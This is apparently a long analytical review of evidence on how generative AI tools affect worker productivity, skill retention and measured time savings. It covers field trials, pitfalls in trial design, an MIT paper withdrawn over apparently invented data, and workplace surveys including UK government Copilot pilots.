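Running a business leaves much more to the user's judgment than answering one email. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave about half of 640 Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The others got business guides, which almost nobody mentioned using. The businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. The assistant answered most questions with three to five suggestions. Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed the owners four times about revenue and profit.

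On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant made businesses that had been in the lower half of performers do nearly 10% worse, and may have made those in the upper half do over 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger. Regression to the mean might explain the pattern at Taobao, but it can't explain this split, because the researchers compared each half with similar businesses that had no assistant.

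Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions each. Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was in the weaker or stronger half, and it did no better than chance. The two groups differed in which suggestions they followed. Among weaker businesses without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. Owners of stronger businesses more often described changes that suited their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

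The researchers conclude that stronger owners were better at screening the advice, and HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* draws the same lesson for managers. But the weaker businesses may also have had less room for error. A price cut that a shop with healthy margins can absorb might wipe out a low-margin shop's profit, even if both owners judged the advice equally well. The assistant also knew only what owners typed, and a current model that could read the accounts might not suggest discounts to a business that can't afford them.

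AI tools therefore do not always narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Weaker workers gain most when they can use the AI's answer unchanged, as in Argentina, and can lose when they have to choose among suggestions of mixed quality, as in Kenya. The pattern may also change as AI improves. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which better AI can first narrow inequality between workers and later widen it, or the reverse, depending partly on whether people who are good at one task are also good at the others.

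### Data science without the training

In spring 2024, BCG invited its consultants to try work outside their training. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes the three 90-minute tasks: cleaning data with Python code, judging statistical analyses, and building a model to predict football results. Of the 573 consultants who began, 487 finished their two assigned tasks. A random half had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short training session on using it. The rest had a session on Google and websites that data scientists use. BCG's data scientists and OpenAI staff designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would fail at them on its own. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

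Consultants with ChatGPT outscored those without it by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. On coding, they finished 14 points behind the data scientists, while those without it finished 63 points behind. Consultants with the least coding experience gained the most in coding and statistics, which narrowed the gap between them and more experienced coders. But consultants who could already code came closest to the data scientists, finishing within five points on both tasks.

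Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses. Those who had used it did no better than those who had not. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which strengthens its wearer only while it is worn. The analogy may be too strong for the evidence, because the test was short and three hours is little time to learn data science by any method. The comparison group had also spent those hours on the tasks, so equal scores could mean that both groups learned something. The newest version, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues' *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, says only that there is "no evidence" of lasting knowledge.

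Using ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at predicting its limits. Afterwards, the researchers asked them how likely ChatGPT was to answer each of seven questions correctly. On the four it could not answer, those who had just used it rated its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the others did.

### After the help stops

The consultants were no better off without the tool, and in some experiments people were worse off. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online trials with 1,222 people in total. A randomly assigned group worked on a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the two trials on fractions, the assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

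| Last three problems | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial overstates the harm because the researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking the assistant. The second trial screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. In that trial, the difference in how often people skipped problems could be due to chance.

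How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, though, so some of those who asked for answers may just have been less interested in fractions.

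Missed practice or a loss of patience could explain these results. People without AI had just practised on a dozen fractions, while people who copied answers had not, though anyone can make up missed practice later. In the third trial, a loss of patience is the likelier cause, because five reading questions give little practice. Nobody earned more for correct answers, so participants had little reason to persist, and a lawyer with a client waiting would probably try harder.

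Other experiments show a broadly similar short-term effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Some of that gap may arise because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback meant to make people think before they took an answer from the assistant. The feedback brought their later unaided scores close to those of people who never had AI, but not above them.

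*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several such experiments and cautions that they do not establish lasting skill loss. One of them, by Karny and colleagues, found neither later harm nor later benefit. Nearly all of the experiments test people minutes after the help ends.

The best-known workplace evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that this finding is contested because the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly. By contrast, senior patent attorneys reviewed drafts better after three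 months with an AI tool, though that result is borderline too.

### What a dependent gain is worth

A gain that depends on the tool still counts if the employer never takes the tool away. Few people worry that accountants have become slow at long division, because nobody has to check a calculator. But someone has to check a language model's answers, and that takes skill that workers may not build by copying them.

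Suppose a model gets 10% of a firm's reports wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, so 4% of reports go out with a mistake. If the reviewers lose practice and catch only 30%, the share rises to 7%. Getting back to 4% would require the model's error rate to fall from 10% to under 6%. Better models may well reach that rate, and then the lost skill would do the firm little harm. If the reviewers' skill fades faster than the model improves, the time saving stays the same while quality falls, and a firm that tracks only hours would miss the decline.

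Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams of consultants who do data science with ChatGPT include a subject expert who can review the work. A firm that stops training juniors because AI lets them produce passable work immediately will find such reviewers harder to hire or promote later.

Workers keep the skills they have learned when they change jobs, so a consultant who learned to code has more to offer a new employer than one who needed ChatGPT for every step. Any other applicant with a subscription could do what the second consultant does.

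A trial that measures output only while people have the tool gives the same figure for both consultants. Testing everyone without AI at the end, as Cruces and colleagues and Wiles and colleagues did, shows the difference between them and takes little extra work. To measure how well staff check AI-written drafts, a firm could plant known mistakes in some every few months and count how many they find.

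## How trials can overstate or miss a gain

A trial can also mismeasure the gain people get while they still have the tool. The errors come from how researchers choose tasks, graders, participants and comparison groups. Some choices raise the estimate and others lower it, and one trial often includes both kinds.

### Tasks that suit the tool

Researchers tend to test AI on work they expect it to do well, which raises the measured gains. The BCG researchers instead revised their brand case until GPT-4 struggled with it. Both kinds of trial show how AI affects the tasks tested, but a firm also needs to know how much of its own work resembles those tasks. Researchers could find out by picking tasks at random from a log of real work, such as last month's claims or client requests.

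Short tasks with all the facts supplied also inflate the measured gain. Participants skip the slow parts of the job, such as finding the right file or asking a colleague what the client meant, and a chatbot that can't see the firm's records does little to speed these up. To include some of this work, researchers can give participants the whole folder instead of the relevant page and time them from when the request arrives.

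The gain in programming trials differed greatly by setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled these trials and found a gain of 0.73 standard deviations in laboratories and 0.19 in companies. The gain in companies could be due to chance.

### Graders, human and artificial

AI makes text longer and smoother, so graders who reward length or polish inflate the measured quality gain. At BCG, wrong recommendations written with AI scored higher for coherence than right ones written without it. Researchers can protect against this by listing the facts and judgments a good answer must contain, and having graders score answers against that list separately from style.

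Inconsistent graders make a gain look smaller, as may have happened with the patent drafts. If graders agree as little as those in the ChatGPT writing trial (a correlation of 0.44) and only one marks each text, a true quality gain of 0.5 standard deviations would be measured as about 0.33. Averaging three graders would raise the measured gain to about 0.42.

AI graders are cheap and consistent, but they may score AI prose too highly or miss the same faults as the tool that produced it. The AI judge of freelance projects accepted two to three times as many as human judges did. The usual check is to have people grade a sample of the same texts, as Cruces and colleagues did in Argentina. Researchers should compare the gains measured by AI and human graders, because AI scores can match human scores closely overall and still be half a point higher for every text written with AI.

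### Novelty, training and expectations

Trials of AI tools can't use a placebo as drug trials can, so participants know whether they have the tool. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI's effect on human performance. The paper reports that results may partly reflect what participants expect AI to do. People with the tool may try harder out of excitement, and those without it may feel cheated and slacken, both of which inflate the measured gain. Those without it may instead work harder to prove that they don't need it, which hides some of the gain.

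Excitement about a new tool fades, so a one-month trial may overstate the lasting gain. But people also get better at using the tool, and a short trial misses that improvement. Reporting the effect month by month would show which is stronger.

A trial may also overstate the gain if its participants get two hours of instruction and a firm's staff get only a login. More instruction doesn't always help, though, as the BCG brand case showed. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool, and those who had to follow a set procedure for using it in pairs wrote worse documents than those who used it as they liked. Researchers can measure the effect of training by assigning it at random, separately from the tool. They can also give the comparison group a session of equal length on something else, as Wiles and colleagues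 did.

### People who already use AI

People in comparison groups increasingly have their own AI tools, which lowers the estimated gain. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it. If 80% of the people offered a tool use it, that group averages 84 minutes. If nobody in the comparison group uses AI, the measured time saving is 16%. If half of the comparison group uses an equally good chatbot, its average falls to 90 minutes and the measured saving shrinks to about 7%, even though AI still saves each user 20 minutes.

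The 7% is the right estimate for an employer considering licences, but it understates what AI has done to office work because half of the comparison group already has the gain. Researchers should therefore state which effect they are estimating and record AI use in both groups.

Keeping a comparison group free of AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, warns that search engines now show AI answers to people who are supposed to have none, and that participants can use public chatbots after hours. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants admit what they used.

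Excluding participants who break the rules creates another problem, because they may be the people who found the tasks hardest. *The impact of generative AI on productivity in knowledge work* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), a trial plan by Louis Lippens and Bram Van der Linden of Ghent University, uses software to record when people in the comparison group switch browser tabs or paste text. The main analysis includes these people, and only a secondary check drops them. The plan puts 55% of participants in the comparison group so that enough remain after the exclusions.

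Some people now refuse to work without AI. When METR, a research group that tests AI systems, paid programmers to do a random half of their tasks without AI, 30% to 50% of the programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do that way (METR 2026). The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, which would make the estimated gain too low. Higher pay and shorter sessions should reduce refusals. Researchers could also give everyone AI and randomly vary which tool they get, but then they learn only how much better one tool is than the other.

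### How many people a trial needs

Small trials miss small gains. Lippens and Van der Linden give the standard formula for the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations:

*smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(1/people with AI + 1/people without)*

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The trial has 138 people with AI and 169 without, so the smallest effect it can detect at those rates is about 0.32 standard deviations.

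If the standard deviation of weekly output across workers is 30% of the average, an effect of 0.32 standard deviations is a gain of about 10%. The table uses the same assumption for a trial with 110 people, the median size among the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, and for one large enough to detect a gain of 3%.

| People in the trial | Smallest detectable effect | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
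| 110 | 0.53 | 16% |
| 307 | 0.32 | 10% |
| 3,136 | 0.10 | 3% |

A trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large. A 3% gain across a whole job would matter a great deal to an employer, but most trials are too small to detect it. They would report "no significant effect", which is easily misread as evidence that the tool does nothing.

A trial needs more people when only some of those offered a tool use it. If 60% use it and each gains 5%, the group gains 3% on average, and the trial needs nearly three times as many people as it would if everyone used it. Measuring workers' output before the trial reduces the number needed. If their earlier output correlates at 0.7 with their later output, adjusting for it cuts the 3,136 people to about 1,600.

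Small trials can also overstate a gain. Suppose the true gain is 3% and researchers run the 307-person trial many times. They will find a statistically significant gain only when chance pushes the estimate above about 6.7%, more than twice the true gain. If journals and newspapers prefer significant results, readers will mostly see these overestimates.

For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter test for new claims, one that limits false alarms to one in 200 instead of one in 20. Trials using this test would need about 70% more people.

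### Old tools and interested companies

Journals take years to publish trials, and the BCG trial took about three. Published results therefore probably understate the gains from current tools, though by how much is hard to guess. In programming, models improved greatly, but Maier and colleagues found that the pooled gain stayed about the same as they added studies from 2022 to 2025.

A model can change during a trial. One person whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. Researchers can ask the supplier to freeze the version, or at least record which version they used. Few teams can afford to repeat a whole trial for each new model, because they would have to recruit new participants. Running the new model alone on the old tasks costs little and shows whether its answers have improved, but not whether people use them better.

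Companies that test their own products have reasons to pick favourable tasks and to highlight whichever outcome improved most. Company researchers do publish unwelcome findings. Microsoft researchers, for example, reported that the procedure for using AI in pairs failed. But that result concerned advice on how to use AI, and a finding that the product itself doesn't work would hurt the company more. Outside researchers can reduce the risk of bias by choosing the outcomes in advance, holding the data themselves and signing a contract that guarantees their right to publish.

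Trials also overstate gains when firms volunteer for them, because those firms presumably expect the tool to suit them. Even among the firms in the Copilot trial, use varied greatly, so the average gain is a poor guide to what a firm that didn't sign up would see. Researchers can describe how the volunteers differ from other firms, or recruit from a randomly chosen list of firms.

Selective publication is harder to see. If 40 firms each ran a trial of a tool that does nothing, about one would get a statistically significant gain by luck, and that firm would have the most reason to publicize its result. For commercial or security reasons, researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Public registries let readers count the trials that started and ask what happened to them.

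### The materials-science paper that MIT disowned

None of these precautions would have exposed a striking result from 2024. That November, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about an AI tool that suggested recipes for new materials to 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and, as The Decoder summarised it, produced 17% more product innovations. The paper reported the largest gains among the best scientists, the reverse of the pattern in customer support.

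As described, the trial had a better design than almost any real one, with random assignment, over a thousand professionals doing their normal jobs, and countable outcomes. Daron Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic", and David Autor said he was "floored". A witness cited it to Congress within weeks, and the European Central Bank also referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

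In January 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Autor and Acemoglu with doubts, according to *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M, and he couldn't see why either would keep such a valuable tool secret. Later that month, Corning filed a complaint over the web address corningresearch.com. The UN agency that handled the case found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.

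Autor and Acemoglu took the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee. On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn and said the author was no longer at MIT. Privacy rules prevented MIT from disclosing the outcome of its review.

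Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them, after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M both told the Journal that they had not run such an experiment or given him data. Dugan and Lahart also compared the April and September 2024 drafts. The number of teams of scientists fell from 421 to 221 between the drafts, and the share of ideas that came from AI fell from over three-quarters to 57%. Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the entire study.

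Some warning signs were visible in the paper itself. BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, by a blogger with a background in materials science, points out that every outcome moved clearly in the expected direction, which rarely happens in real workplaces. The paper also gave almost no explanation of its comparison of crystal structures, a task specialists find difficult. The blogger thinks reviewers at an economics journal might have missed this because they would not have been materials scientists.

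Random assignment and a large sample don't make a result reliable if only one person has seen the data. Readers can be more confident if the company confirms that the trial took place, a second person has handled the raw data, and someone who knows the work has read the paper. An anonymous company makes the first of these hard to check, but honest studies often need to withhold the company's name. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not name the software company they studied. Their findings are more secure because the study had three authors and researchers have since found gains from similar tools at other companies.

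Even an honestly reported gain can shrink when a trial is repeated. Repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find less than half the original effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. A manager who reads about a single trial with a 40% gain would be wise to plan for 20% or less until someone has repeated it.

### Trials registered in 2026

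Three recent entries in the American Economic Association's trial registry address some of these problems.

Lippens and Van der Linden planned to recruit 307 people who were about to start work or had just started. In their design, everyone does four online tasks (writing, summarising information, coming up with creative ideas and reading data), and a random group can use OpenAI's o4-mini. The main outcome averages each person's speed and quality into one score. This guards against reporting only the better of the two, but someone who is fast and careless can score the same as someone who is slow and good. At the end, everyone tries to recall their own creative ideas without AI. The tasks are short and self-contained, and GPT-5, a newer model than o4-mini, was already out when the trial began.

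*AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) describes a much larger trial with thousands of sales and support staff at a big technology company. A random group got a set of AI tools in 2024 and 2025, including one that listens to calls and suggests what to say. Bloom and Moore plan to measure how often staff win a sale, whether they stay in the job and what they learn, as well as whether customers come back and how those customers' businesses do. To keep the two groups separate, each customer deals only with staff who have the tools or only with staff who don't.

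This trial could show whether average output rises because workers improve or because the weaker ones leave. But the company ran the experiment itself, and Bloom and Moore will see only summary results. They registered the trial in May 2026, after the company had analysed sales and rolled the tools out to everyone, so registration can't rule out that the company shared its data because the results were favourable.

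*Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* (Wu, 2026) describes three experiments that Wu ran with Zhenyu Zhu and a customer-service company. Students play customers in 1,228 enquiries without knowing whether a person or an AI agent is answering. Some enquiries involve one kind of task, such as a factual question about a product, and others combine several, such as advising the customer and then closing a sale. If the agent does well on single tasks and badly on combinations, results from separate tasks will overstate what it can do in a whole job. Both people and AI agents handle one customer at a time in the experiments, although an AI agent can serve many at once, so the results will provide more evidence about quality than about productivity.

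### A trial of a whole job

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also proposes that researchers state a result together with its population, comparison and time period. The result from the trial in England would be roughly that, among 259 science teachers, ChatGPT and a guide cut lesson planning by 25 minutes a week over ten weeks, compared with planning without generative AI. The claim that AI makes office workers more productive omits all of those limits. To test it, researchers would have to sample the people, tasks and months that a normal trial leaves out.

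For one job, such as handling insurance claims, the trial could work like this:

1. Researchers draw firms at random from a list of insurers and pay them enough that most agree to take part. They register the outcomes beforehand and hold the data.
2. Chance decides which teams get the tool now and which get it in nine months. Waiting teams keep whatever AI they already use, and software records how much both groups use.
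3. Every week, a computer picks tasks at random from each firm's records, including the dull and awkward ones. Nobody knows in advance which tasks it will pick.
4. The people who receive the work judge it without knowing whether AI helped. A claims manager decides whether she could send the letter as it stood, and the firm tracks whether the customer appealed.
5. For each sampled task, researchers add up everyone's time. This includes giving the tool instructions, checking its answer, a colleague's corrections, and any rework when a mistake surfaces months later.

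Output per hour is then the number of letters that managers could use, divided by all the hours spent on them. Assigning whole teams stops colleagues from passing tips to the comparison group, but the trial then needs more people because teammates' results resemble one another. If 5% of the variation in output lies between teams of ten, detecting a 3% gain would take about 4,500 people instead of 3,136. Measuring their output beforehand would reduce that number.

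The result would still apply only to claims handling. A conclusion about office work in general would also require a random sample of jobs, and the tool could be outdated by the end of the nine months. But once the records and judges are in place, the firms could keep assigning the latest model to new teams each quarter and measure whether the gain grows as the models improve.

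## Self-reported time savings and usage counts

Few employers will pay for a trial of a whole job, so most figures for the time AI saves across a workforce come from asking workers. The usual question appears in the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They ask people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many additional hours they would have needed without it "to complete the same amount of work". Someone who worked 40 hours and answers "two" has saved 5%.

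Suppose a survey asks a human resources officer how much time a chatbot saved her last week, when she used it to draft three letters, look up a rule on parental leave and summarise a meeting she had missed. She has to estimate how long the letters would have taken her by hand, though she may not have written one unaided for months. She might have found the leave rule with a search engine in a minute. The summary saved her an hour if she would otherwise have gone to the meeting, and nothing if she would have skipped it. She then has to subtract the time she spent typing requests and correcting drafts, and she may not know if a colleague had to fix one of the letters. Most people presumably give a round number instead of working all this out.

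The answer options also matter. Those described in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* run from less than one additional hour to more than four, which leaves no suitable answer for someone whom AI slowed down. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* describes a survey that did allow for this. Among people who had used AI at work in the past week, 10% said it saved them no time and 3% said it made them lose time.

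### What workers reported

Bick, Blandin and Deming ask American workers their question every quarter in the Real-Time Population Survey. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the four rounds up to May 2026 reached nearly 14,000 workers, or about 3,500 per round. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the results for the second quarter of 2026. *AI and Time at Work*, by Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), reports a larger survey that Northeastern University ran in summer 2026. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* for the Bank of Korea, asked workers about each of their main tasks instead of the whole week.

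| Survey | Workers asked | Used AI at work | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | US workers in a household survey | 55% ever, about 39% in the past week | Most common answer: one to two hours that week |
| Real-Time Population Survey, second quarter of 2026 | About 3,500 in the US | 39.2% in the past week | 2.2% of all work hours |
| Northeastern, June to August 2026 | 20,275 in the US | 45% at least monthly | 33% of workers save at least an hour a week, 9% save eight or more |
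| Bank of Korea, May to June 2025 | 5,512 in South Korea | 37.4% in the past week | 1.4% of all work hours |

The results of the first two surveys are closer than their headline figures. The Census Bureau's 55% includes anyone who has ever used AI for one of 11 job tasks, and 30% of those people had not used it in the past week. Excluding them leaves about 39% of workers, the same share as in the Real-Time Population Survey. The time savings are also similar. If people saved the midpoint of their answer range, and those who chose "more than four hours" saved between five and eight, the Census answers imply a saving of 1.8% to 2.2% of a 40-hour week across all workers.

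Northeastern's figures are higher, mainly because the 9% of workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved. In the Census survey, only about 6% of workers said they had saved more than four hours. Some of the gap may come from Northeastern asking about a typical week instead of the last one, since people may describe a good week as typical. Northeastern also recruited its respondents online without random sampling. It weighted them to match the population by age, education and other traits, but people who answer online surveys may still use AI more than others with the same traits.

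The Korean workers reported saving less than Americans did at the time (1.4% of all hours compared with 1.8%). About half of those who had used AI in the past week reported almost no change in their working time, while a few reported saving more than 20%. The survey questions may explain part of the gap between the countries, because Suh and Oh asked about one task at a time, which gives people less to add up, and let them answer that a task now took longer. But Korean and American workers may also use AI differently.

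### Why the headlines differ

Published figures vary in large part because they define "user" differently. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees in February 2026. The headline figure includes people who use AI only occasionally over a year, while 28% use it daily or weekly.

Average time savings are also much higher among users than among all workers. The Real-Time Population Survey's figure of 2.2% of work hours is an average over all workers, including the 61% who had not used AI that week. Among users alone, the savings come to about 5.5%, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. OpenAI's figure of 40 to 60 minutes a day comes from people at firms that pay for its product, on days when they used it.

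The amount of work done with AI's help is harder to measure than the time saved. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that people choose a range for how long they used AI on each day they used it. Someone who chose 15 minutes to an hour for every workday could have used it for 1.25 to 5 hours that week, and the researchers take the midpoint. For late 2024, the paper behind the survey, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, puts the share of work hours assisted between 1% and 7%. The 6.3% reported for the second quarter of 2026 is also a midpoint. Dividing the 2.2% of hours saved by that figure implies that an hour of work with AI saves about 21 minutes, but this estimate is no more exact than the 6.3%.

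Survey wording can change results a great deal. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* shows that measured adoption jumped as soon as the bureau began asking about any business function. According to TechInformed, the old series had reached about 10%, while the new wording gives about 18%. A separate Federal Reserve survey estimated that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI, but that figure gives large employers more weight because it counts workers instead of firms.

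Software companies tend to publish the largest numbers. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports that Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, surveyed 3,200 business leaders and found that 85% of employees save one to seven hours a week with AI. Only a third of the workers in Northeastern's survey said they saved an hour or more, but Workday presumably asked people at companies that already use AI. Workday also found that workers lose nearly 40% of the saved time to rework, so the net savings are smaller.

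### Copilot in British ministries

The UK government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot from October to December 2024. Near the end, it asked them how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, with options from almost nothing to more than an hour. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average of 26 minutes, calculated by using the midpoint of each range and counting "more than an hour" as 60 minutes.

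The figure of 26 minutes a day comes from the 7,115 people who replied, who were keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, while about a fifth of all licence holders went a month without opening it. There was no comparison group. Most respondents also had a reason to overestimate the saving, as 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot. The saving comes to 2.2 hours a week, about what American users reported. That shows that people in both countries answer such questions in much the same way, and both groups could be wrong by a similar amount.

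The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied time savings more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), its analysts asked staff to keep a diary for a week, recording each use of Copilot, how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Staff also noted whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task at all without it. If either answer was no, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss.

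These corrections cut the average saving per use from about an hour to about 26 minutes, with each kind of task weighted by how often it appeared in the 300 diaries. Most of the drop comes from tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. For example, someone who spends half an hour making a chart with Copilot, and thinks it would have taken three hours by hand, may report saving two and a half hours even if they would never have made the chart without it. The correction is somewhat harsh, because the chart may still be worth something.

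The analysts then watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had a colleague mark the results blind. The table compares the diary estimates with what the analysts observed.

| Task | Saving in diaries, before and after correction | Observed time with and without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 120 and 36 minutes | 25.0 and 20.6 minutes | 1.5 and 2.7 |
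| Making slides | 48 and 0 minutes | 10.8 and 18.5 minutes | 1.5 and 5 |
| Summarising reports or research | 96 and 48 minutes | 12.6 and 41.6 minutes | 4 and 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 12 and 12 minutes | 7.5 and 7.7 minutes | 4.3 and 4 |

Copilot saved time on summaries in both the diaries and the observations. The two differ most on data analysis, where the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate. On slides, Copilot users finished sooner but did much worse work, so the time saving was not a productivity gain. So few people were observed that one weak Excel user could have produced the data analysis result, and the Department for Business and Trade treats the observations only as a supplement to the diaries.

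Microsoft's logs show that the department's licence holders took an average of 72 Copilot actions each over the three months, or 1.14 per working day. To save the reported 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. That is possible for a meeting summary but not for an email, and email was among the most common uses. The evaluation found no robust evidence that the department had become more productive, though it collected little data on productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no difference.

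The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a six-month trial of Copilot with 3,549 office staff, according to *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026). The evaluation used regression analysis to estimate a saving of 19 minutes a day, lower than the cross-government figure. Nine in ten users said Copilot saved them time.

### Expected and recorded time

Experiments can directly measure how far people misjudge the time AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people in total, using 24 tasks that take under five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot, and others did the tasks.

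People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. They predicted the time without AI accurately (99 seconds, compared with 93.7 recorded), but the tasks took 86 seconds with AI, not the 43 they expected. They apparently did not account for the time spent using the chatbot. Writing the request took 49 seconds on average, and waiting for the answer and reading it took the rest. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower than people without it.

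Using AI did not correct the mistake. People assigned to use it for two tasks were more convinced afterwards that it was faster, and they chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. People may believe, and report, that AI saves time because it makes work feel easier. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a study of 1,237 people, found that tasks took as long with AI as without it but felt like less effort.

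These tasks are much smaller than most office work, and writing a request takes a much smaller share of the time on a two-hour report. The participants also made predictions, while surveys ask people to look back. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, Yu and colleagues can compare averages but can't tell how wrong any one person was. Platformer recounts the best-known comparison of the same people's beliefs and results, METR's trial with software developers, who took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Comparable data for office workers are scarce.

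Employers' records usually measure something other than the time savings that workers report, so they are a limited check on those claims. Fortune (2025) reported that the Danish workers whose recorded hours had not changed said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time. Both can be true if the workers filled that time with other work.

Activity logs can mislead as well. ActivTrak, which sells staff-monitoring software, compared the activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they began using AI. Fortune (2026) reports that they spent more time on every kind of activity afterwards, with increases from 27% to 346%, and takes this as evidence that AI adds to people's workload. But if every activity grew by at least 27%, a 40-hour week would have grown to at least 50.8 hours. More likely, people started using AI as they took on more computer work, or the software recorded more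 of what they did.

### Two hundred queries a month

Many employers track how often staff use AI, which is easier to count than the time it saves. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office and sales staff an AI assistant in March 2025. The assistant could search the company's technical documents and customer records, but only 14.8% of the staff tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. It warned those who missed the target once and fined those who missed it repeatedly about 2% of their monthly pay.

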